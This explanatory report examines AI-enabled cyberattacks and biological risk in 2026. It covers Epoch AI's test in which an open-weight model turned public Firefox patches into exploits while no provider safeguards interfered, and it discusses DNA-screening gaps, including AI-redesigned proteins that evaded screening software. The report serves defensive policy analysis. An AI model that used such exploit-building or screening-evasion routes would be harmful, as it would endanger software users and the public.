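*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that shows how cheaply attackers can now exploit the patch gap with a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the information that was public when Mozilla released each of six versions of Firefox between 17 September and 26 October, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

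The model compromised all six versions. In each case it built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, even if they clicked on nothing. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords and log in to some of the victim's accounts. Firefox has about 200 million users.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. They spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 excludes this preparation, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more for the first attack.

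No provider's safeguards interfered with the work, including those on Z.ai's own service. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they say it otherwise looked the same as a real attack.

Besides the patch gap, attacks on the most recent versions used a separate, unpublished flaw that let the model get past Firefox's remaining protections. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks harder. But unless Mozilla introduced the flaw after its large search with Mythos Preview, the flaw had still been in Firefox for months after that search.

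Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them too. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kumari reports that Anthropic had already produced a working Chrome exploit with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. That took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of running the model and $20.40. But the test started from flaws that were already public, so an up-to-date copy of Chrome was presumably protected.

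Firefox and Chrome both release updates every week. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, a weekly schedule can leave several days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release, and delivering them faster. They also advise against simultaneously publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

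Mozilla announced a similar plan on 29 October, which Thomas describes in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Mozilla intends to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences at different times, so that an attacker who learns about one layer has fewer clues about the next. It already keeps some tests private until users have the fix, because a test can reveal what triggers a flaw.

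Keeping fixes private prevents outsiders from reviewing them, and open-source projects rely on that review. It also protects users only until the update is released, because attackers can use the update to work out the flaw. Mythos Preview built exploits from Windows fixes without seeing any source code, and Ament and colleagues expect open-weight models to get better at this. Once an update is public, the only remedy is to install it quickly.

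### Defences that do not depend on patches

Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaws, or limit what an attacker gains from one. The PHP flaws were memory-safety errors, which let a program use parts of the computer's memory that it should not. Older languages such as C++ rely on programmers to avoid these errors, while newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

The difficulty is the amount of old code. Mozilla helped Rust succeed early on by building and adopting it, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++. Rust also prevents only certain types of flaw, though very common ones. A Rust program can still let the wrong person log in if the programmer got the rules wrong.

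Formal verification means writing a precise description of what a program should do and then proving that the code does it. It can give stronger assurance than testing because a proof can cover every input, while tests check only particular ones. The work used to need rare mathematical skill and was too slow for most large programs, but AI may be able to do much of it.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it had used formal verification on more than 100 open-source libraries. It said this had uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years, despite trillions of test runs. This is promising for libraries that thousands of other programs rely on, because verifying one library can protect all of those programs.

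Sundararajan warns that a proof is only as good as the mathematical description it relies on. Someone still has to check that this description captures what the developers wanted, and it always leaves out some details of the real system. For example, a proof that a bank's software never lets an account go below zero would not show that the software pays the right person, and it usually would not cover hardware faults. She also complains that AI companies announce such results in large batches, which other people have to check without pay.

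Isolation is meant to protect a computer even when some flaws remain. Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment, called a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the web page's process and another to escape the sandbox. If the toy model's 100 flaws are split equally between two such layers, and the attacker needs a usable flaw in both, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 15% when each side finds 99% of the flaws. But if the computer is missing a tenth of its fixes, the chance is still about 99%, because both layers have several unpatched flaws. Isolation therefore works best alongside fast patching. Epoch AI's experiment also showed that a model can now find and combine the flaws needed to get through more than one layer.

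Some weaknesses may lie outside any single program. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI might find flaws in hardware, and that he no longer expected people could patch every bug. In early December, three US government bodies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz reported their statements in *AI #197* but said the facts behind them were not yet clear. If researchers broke a common encryption method, everyone who used it would have to replace it, which could take much longer than installing a patch.

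### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

Black October tested a prediction by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open-weight models. In April, his newsletter Interconnects had published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, though he admitted that Mythos was a harder case than earlier models, whose feared risks had been more hypothetical. A few weeks before Black October, he went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April.

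His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he could see little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to cause more security incidents, but thought it would speed up existing trends rather than create a new level of danger. He argued that the prediction that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure was testable and seemed to be turning out wrong.

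A quiet September after GLM-5.3's release in August does not show that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been followed by the same quiet. Defenders had been using Mythos to fix flaws for twenty weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, and software would still have had those flaws in April. A month is also a short time for criminals to learn to use a new model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag that suggests GLM-5.3 may have been weaker than Mythos.

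On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not a disaster.

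Lambert still thought some warnings had gone too far, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster". He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in causing harm. An attacker using the Firefox exploit, for example, also has to get people to visit a malicious page. He took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

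The Center for AI Safety looked at many of the same events and was much more alarmed. It warned that defences might adapt too slowly, leaving a period in which attackers knew of many flaws that nobody could patch efficiently and could use them to disrupt all kinds of services that depend on computers. It pointed to a wave of attacks on Japanese and South Korean companies and the falling cost of attacks. After someone attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets in October, researchers at the security company Claroty found that AI could help them build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the real attackers used AI.

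Much of the disagreement is about what happens next. Lambert expects people to continue to get by and fix the most urgent problems, while the Center for AI Safety fears that attacks will come faster than repairs. A month of serious incidents without a collapse is compatible with both views.

None of these accounts describes anything close to the 100 deaths or 500 injuries in the definition of mass harm that RAND reproduces. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* in late October that there had not been major damage because security testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important break-ins. He thought this would not last, because criminals would eventually do the same.

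The definition's financial threshold, losses above $1 billion, is easier to reach. At the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert mentions the case but considers cryptocurrency a poor guide to new dangers because the industry has a long history of large thefts. He gives no evidence that AI was involved. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, before today's AI models existed, so losses above $1 billion would not by themselves show that AI had made cyberattacks catastrophic. Nobody has published a total for losses from the November outages, and if hurried patching caused the outages, some of those losses came from defensive work.

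Deaths are more likely to come from attacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure, whose operators are often the slowest to install fixes. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, which sells AI for security work, wrote on 22 October that security would get much worse before it got better, and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. That figure is only a guess, and even if he is right about well-maintained software, some infrastructure goes unpatched for years or decades.

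## Can society be defended against engineered pathogens if AI spreads the know-how?

Society can make an engineered pandemic harder to start and less deadly even if AI teaches many more people biology, but most of the defences are unfinished. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order whichever AI model the buyer used. Masks, cleaner air and early warning can slow even a new pathogen. In late 2026, however, American rules on DNA orders applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and the evidence for the physical defences was uneven.

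An attack with a pathogen is harder to launch than a cyberattack, but also harder to stop. A hacker can download a model, build an exploit and launch it from one computer. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a supplier or colleague may notice. Once released, though, a contagious pathogen copies itself as the WannaCry worm did, and it has no kill switch like the web address that was registered to stop WannaCry's spread. A software company can send a fix to every user within a day, whereas a vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time.

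Developing and approving a vaccine against COVID-19 took 326 days, from the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to Britain's approval of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. No previous vaccine had been developed and approved so quickly, but by then countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths.

### What AI adds for a beginner

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI can make up for a lack of laboratory training. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The companies'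 safety classifiers were off, so they did not block any of the AI group's requests.

The five tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to measure the effect of AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling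 of the odds of success.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, which estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

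In the earlier invented example, a 1.4-fold increase would raise the number of capable attackers from ten a year to 14, and a 2.6-fold increase would raise it to 26. Both are well short of the hundred assumed there. The comparison is rough because the trial measured separate laboratory tasks. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project.

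AI models do much better on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The beginners in the laboratory trial could use o3 but still did not become competent virologists.

Hong and colleagues suggest beginners could not tell when an answer was wrong or think of the right follow-up question. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn hands-on skills by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, but the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

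The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived during its last few weeks. In June 2026 Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wrote that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

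The trial also tested only beginners. A biology graduate who can spot a bad answer would need less help and might gain more from the same model. If so, AI's main effect could be to make partly trained people more capable, an effect the trial did not measure.

### How a supplier checks an order

A model can explain how to build something, but it cannot supply the DNA. For many kinds of engineered pathogen, someone has to turn a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material, and most laboratories buy that material from a company. Screening takes place at this point. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares it to a security check for custom orders. A thorough check has five steps:

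1. The customer sends the supplier a file containing the sequence they want.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the order usually goes ahead.
3. If something matches, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want it. Many do, because vaccine researchers work with parts of dangerous viruses.
4. The supplier ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. It may also alert the authorities.
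5. The supplier keeps a record, so that investigators can later find out who bought what.

Screening DNA orders controls access to materials, so it does not depend on keeping any AI model secret. Even if a million people had downloaded a model that could design a pathogen, a supplier could still refuse to make the DNA for them. Screening also places little burden on most lawful users, because ordinary orders don't match anything on the list of dangerous sequences. In these respects, it resembles controls on enriched uranium more than controls on model weights. The comparison with uranium is limited, however, because hundreds of companies make DNA and a laboratory can own a machine that makes it.

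### Where dangerous orders can get through

The most obvious gap in screening is coverage. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But a supplier that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster, which puts companies that do screen at a competitive disadvantage.

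ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's gene synthesis suppliers. The country has no national rules on screening, although large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders.

Suppliers that promise to screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. A supplier that checks each order separately cannot see what the same customer has bought elsewhere. Researchers are in the early stages of developing checks that consider several orders together.

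Most screening software looks for resemblance to a known threat, but AI tools can redesign a protein so that it resembles the original less and may still do the same job. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and found that screening software missed many of them. They told the software's developers before publication, and the developers released a fix. On average, the improved tools caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

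The repair resembles a software patch, and a few developers could install it for many suppliers. Nobody made the proteins, so the remaining 3% may include versions that would not work. Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated tools' performance varied in later tests with fragments of AI-redesigned sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based systems will probably fail to detect AI-generated agents over time, and calls for a standard system that itself uses AI.

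Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity foundation that helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, wants screening to be much more widespread by 2030. Its target is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and caught nine dangerous orders in ten, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid detection entirely. The foundation therefore also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

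Some routes avoid suppliers altogether. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can modify DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Natural pathogens are another route. A front company like Aum Shinrikyo's might also get past a customer check.

### The law in late 2026

American screening was voluntary at first. After scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, companies developed software to check orders, and the government published its first guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of research funding, so scientists with federal money for the life sciences would have to buy from suppliers that met its framework.

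The framework had two stages. In the first, planned for April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). In the second, planned for 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would also look for sequences that contribute to disease, even if they don't come from a listed agent. Ram (2026) described the change as a shift from screening for resemblance to screening for function.

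In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed by 15 months. On 2 October 2026, eleven days before the stricter standard was due, Ram reported that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply it. Suppliers can look up a list of pathogens fairly easily, but they need agreed methods to decide what an unfamiliar sequence might do.

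The stricter stage had little time to make a difference. On 5 November the White House replaced the whole framework with a new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
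- Those suppliers must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check orders of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has approved.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

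Testing by NIST is an improvement on letting suppliers vouch for themselves. But the agency may not have the money to do it, since the policy makes its duties depend on available funding. Machines already in laboratories are another weak point, because manufacturers may offer to replace them or buy them back but the policy does not require it.

The scheme's largest omission is everyone without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal money. A private company or a person working alone can buy from a supplier outside the scheme. Suppliers that sell to customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to.

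Congress could close this gap. On 29 January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. If the bills don't pass before that Congress begins in January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

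The bills have unusually broad support. On 3 June the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and former national-security officials in signing an open letter that asked for compulsory screening and record-keeping. They warned of a real possibility that AI would meaningfully erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, DNA manufacturers including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed.

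The signatories also had interests of their own. ChinaTalk observes that screening imposes little cost on AI developers, because DNA suppliers do most of the work. Large suppliers already screen, so a mandatory rule would mainly add costs for their competitors. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) supports such rules but warns that they could entrench large companies. These interests are no reason to reject the proposal, since customers and the public would also benefit from it.

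An American law would also affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and that American rules could affect about half of global orders because foreign companies want to sell to those buyers. The European Union is considering compulsory screening, which it could adopt in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance. Attackers could still look for suppliers in countries with no rules.

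### Delay, detect and defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the November policy because it would make misuse harder, but criticised its gaps. He treats screening as only one part of a longer plan, which he set out in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The paper warned that tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to start new pandemics within a decade.

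The first part of the plan is to delay the spread of that ability. Esvelt proposed universal DNA screening, a treaty against experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, and compulsory insurance for laboratories whose work could lead to a catastrophe. The second part is to detect any pathogen spreading exponentially, including one that nobody has described. The last part is to defend people by blocking nearly all infections while essential workers keep food, water, power and hospitals going. He did not want to rely on vaccines, because they might come too late, especially if someone released several pathogens at once.

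The order matters because each delay gives governments time to build the other defences, as the adaptation buffer is meant to do for software. Esvelt's estimate of tens of thousands is uncertain. It is based on the number of people with suitable training, but Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows that training and money do not guarantee success. It also depends on scientists publicly identifying dangerous viruses. His plan would be useful even if the true number were far smaller, because a contagious pathogen can spread from a single successful release.

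*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August, discusses similar topics in a different order. It starts with prevention, which covers AI models, biological data and DNA screening, then moves on to detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project, was President Biden's homeland security adviser.

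Preparation might discourage some attacks as well as limit their damage. A government that wanted to cripple a rival would gain less from an outbreak that the rival could contain in weeks, and might fear retaliation if investigators could trace it. Deterrence is less reliable against a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible or a person who expects to die. Such attackers might still try, or might choose a country with weaker defences, so preparation would then have to work by reducing the harm.

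### Finding an outbreak early

Most surveillance looks for known diseases, as when a hospital tests for influenza or a city checks its sewage for COVID-19. Untargeted sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers, and computers search for any sequence that is becoming more common. It could in principle detect an engineered virus before anyone has developed a test for it.

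The time gained depends on how fast the outbreak is growing:

*days gained = doubling time × log₂(old detection threshold ÷ new detection threshold)*

If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when 0.1% of a city is infected gives about ten days' more warning than one that needs 1%. In a city of a million people, that is 1,000 infections instead of 10,000. But detecting something ten times rarer means sequencing roughly ten times as much genetic material, so each extra three days of warning about doubles the sequencing needed.

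The evidence comes mainly from variants of a known virus. During the pandemic, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention programme that swabbed arriving air travellers found one new form of the Omicron variant a week before anyone else in the country reported it, and another six weeks before. The programme tested for COVID-19, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar pathogen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring systems failed.

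Early warning saves lives only if people act on it. Ten days' warning could be enough to distribute masks already in a warehouse, but would not be enough to manufacture them.

### Masks and clean air

A respirator filters the air its wearer breathes, so its protection doesn't depend on which airborne pathogen is present. In tests, an N95 filters out at least 95% of particles. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters can filter out more and last for years. At an illustrative price of $30 each, buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost a country $1.5 billion, excluding storage, spare filters and fitting.

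Respirators have done less well in trials than in the laboratory. Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned health workers in four countries to wear N95s or ordinary medical masks when treating patients with COVID-19. Infection rates were 9.3% with N95s and 10.5% with medical masks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The workers could also have caught the virus at home or when they took their masks off. In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) found that a campaign that raised mask-wearing from about 13% to 42% reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%.

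These trials measured the effect of wearing masks some of the time in an ordinary pandemic. People might wear a good respirator much more consistently if the disease killed a third of those it infected, though that is hard to test in advance. Supply was a more basic problem in 2020. That March, American health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need over a year of a severe pandemic.

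Cleaning the air protects people without asking them to wear anything. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, pass indoor air through filters, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate pathogens. The Wells–Riley equation gives a simple estimate of the benefit:

*chance of infection = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)*

Here *I* is the number of infectious people in the room, *q* the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, *p* the rate at which a person breathes, *t* the time spent there, and *Q* the flow of clean air. If someone has a 50% chance of infection during a long meeting, doubling *Q* cuts that to about 29%, and increasing it sixfold cuts it to about 11%. The equation assumes the air is well mixed, so it underestimates the risk to someone close to an infectious person.

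Air-cleaning technology ranges from ordinary to experimental. Anyone can buy a portable filter for a few hundred dollars or less. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin, so they can run while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five lamps removed more than 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber, equivalent to changing the air 184 times an hour. The lamps cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and produce some ozone, which good ventilation has to remove.

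Ultraviolet disinfection has had mixed results in occupied buildings. In schools near Philadelphia in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with an early version of the lights, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later school studies found much smaller effects, probably because children also caught measles on buses and in other places without the lights.

### Faster vaccines

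Vaccines remain the best way to end an outbreak that other defences have only slowed. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when the researchers used excess deaths to allow for unreported cases. Researchers can now design a candidate vaccine within days of reading a pathogen's genome, because they can rewrite the genetic instructions in a messenger-RNA vaccine for a new target. Trials and manufacturing take most of the remaining time.

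The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to have a new vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days. It plans to develop vaccines in advance for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, and to keep trial networks and factories prepared. CEPI's five-year plan from 2022 had a budget of $3.5 billion. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that having vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8 million more deaths from COVID-19.

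A hundred days is still a long time in an uncontrolled outbreak. If infections doubled every three days from a single case, and nothing slowed them, they would pass eight billion in 99 days. Real outbreaks slow earlier as people become immune or stay at home, but other defences still need to hold an outbreak back until vaccines are ready. Designing vaccines by virus family might also fail against a pathogen built to be unlike its relatives.

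Political support for this preparation can disappear. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The same technology had produced the vaccine that Britain approved in 326 days.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

The argument that attackers have the advantage starts from the difference in effort. An attacker needs one pathogen, while a defender who relies on vaccines needs a separate vaccine for each pathogen and has to deliver it to billions of people. The attacker can also choose the time and place, and may choose a disease for which no vaccine exists. AI could help attackers design pathogens and defenders design vaccines, but only defenders have to run safety trials.

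This reasoning is much weaker against defences that do not depend on which pathogen is used. An airborne pathogen has to travel through air, whatever its genes, so a filter that removes one will remove others. These defences can also be imperfect and still work, because an outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three, the defences have to prevent just over two-thirds of transmission.

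Several modest measures can together bring the average number of people each case infects below one. Suppose clean air cuts transmission by 40%, masks by 30%, and isolation of the sick by 25%. If their effects are independent, the average falls from 3 to 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.95, and the outbreak slowly dies out. Defences can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every route of transmission, whereas a single remaining software flaw may be enough for a hacker.

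A more contagious disease is much harder to contain. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, the defences have to prevent more than 90% of transmission, and with the three measures above each person would still infect about three others on average. The combined reduction may also be smaller than this if the effects overlap, since the people who wear masks may be the same people who stay at home. None of these measures guarantees much protection inside a household, and clean air does little against diseases that spread by touch or through food.

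If an attack used a disease that does not pass between people, there would be no chain of infection to break. Filters could still protect people inside a building, but each person exposed outdoors would need treatment. Defence would therefore depend more on detection, stockpiled medicines and controls on the materials.

The comparison also depends on which defences are in place before the attack. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation because both help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Clean air also helps in both cases, so a school can justify the cost of filters by the reduction in winter flu, without estimating the risk from AI.

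## Does the spread of AI leave fortification as the only defence?

The spread of capable AI models makes fortification much more important but does not leave it as the only defence. Controls on a model lose most of their effect once anyone can download an equally good one, but suppliers can still refuse to sell a dangerous material, police can still catch people before they attack, and developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of the models they publish. Fortification comes closest to being the only defence against cyberattacks, which need no scarce material.

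### The argument

The case for relying on fortification alone has three steps:

1. Once one AI model has a dangerous capability, the cost of matching it falls until small groups can have it too.
2. To keep it from them, governments would have to watch and restrict more and more people, and would eventually fail anyway.
3. Access control is therefore hopeless in the long run, so societies can only make attacks fail or do less damage.

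Good evidence supports the first step, but how soon a capability spreads depends largely on whether capable developers publish their models' weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

The third step is the weakest because its conclusion is about access control in general, while the first two steps are about access to AI models. A company that checks DNA orders can still refuse a suspicious customer, no matter how many people have the model.

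Two of the clearest arguments against AI nonproliferation do not include the third step. Toner lists screening access to key materials and services among useful preparations. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommend screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials. They call these measures resilience, but under the definitions used here the measures are material access control.

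### How intrusive would control become?

Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind nonproliferation. She agrees that better AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society is not ready to prevent them reliably. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent such models from spreading. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective, as she illustrates with an analogy to controlling ever smaller amounts of uranium.

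This objection is much stronger against permanent control than against a short delay. While only a few companies have a capability, restricting it mainly affects them and their customers. Once small groups can train a model with that capability themselves, control becomes far more intrusive, because governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Toner supports delaying open releases for this reason. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also want only a delay of a year or two, so part of the dispute is about what "nonproliferation" means.

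A delay helps only if defenders use it. If they start work when the capability first appears, then

*exposed period = time needed to build defences − time until attackers get the capability*

If defences take 36 months to put in place and the capability spreads after five, society is exposed for 31 months. Delaying the spread by another year cuts that to 19. But if defenders start only when attackers get the model, society is exposed for 36 months with or without the delay.

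Toner admits that her strategy could fail. If AI brought several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also find a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that have already spread, or power companies might prove too hard to reform. She claims only that preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

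Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about government power. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI has dangers even its developers cannot foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
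- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 had all three. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would have the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every such measure, and they consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that could give defenders time.

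Critics of access control expect stronger controls to escalate. To keep a capability from spreading, a government might have to license models, ban some open releases and perhaps restrict where researchers can travel. The critics ask supporters of control to say where the restrictions would stop. A published danger threshold and an expiry date would answer much of this objection, but the June directive had neither.

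They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do propose several layers of protection, but publishing a dangerous model weakens all of them at once.

Fortification can be brittle too. A vaccine may depend on a few factories, and a software fix on one overworked volunteer. Defences that fail for different reasons are more reliable together. Publishing a model's weights defeats its safeguards but does not affect a DNA supplier's checks, so it is useful to have both.

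Kapoor and Narayanan's historical evidence is less convincing for today's models. They point out that fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, yet they became mainly defensive tools. But a fuzzer usually reports a crash, which a skilled person still has to turn into an attack. GLM-5.3 did that step too when it compromised six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

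### The case for denying access

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage only against rival great powers, because they consider terrorists and small hostile states less predictable. They want to limit what those groups can do rather than use threats to change their intentions.

They also propose a rule for deciding which technologies should spread. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more and could cause catastrophic harm, governments should restrict it. If it helps attackers more but the harm would stay local, whether to restrict it is debatable. They judge that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in attacks on critical infrastructure, so they would restrict AI that is very good at either.

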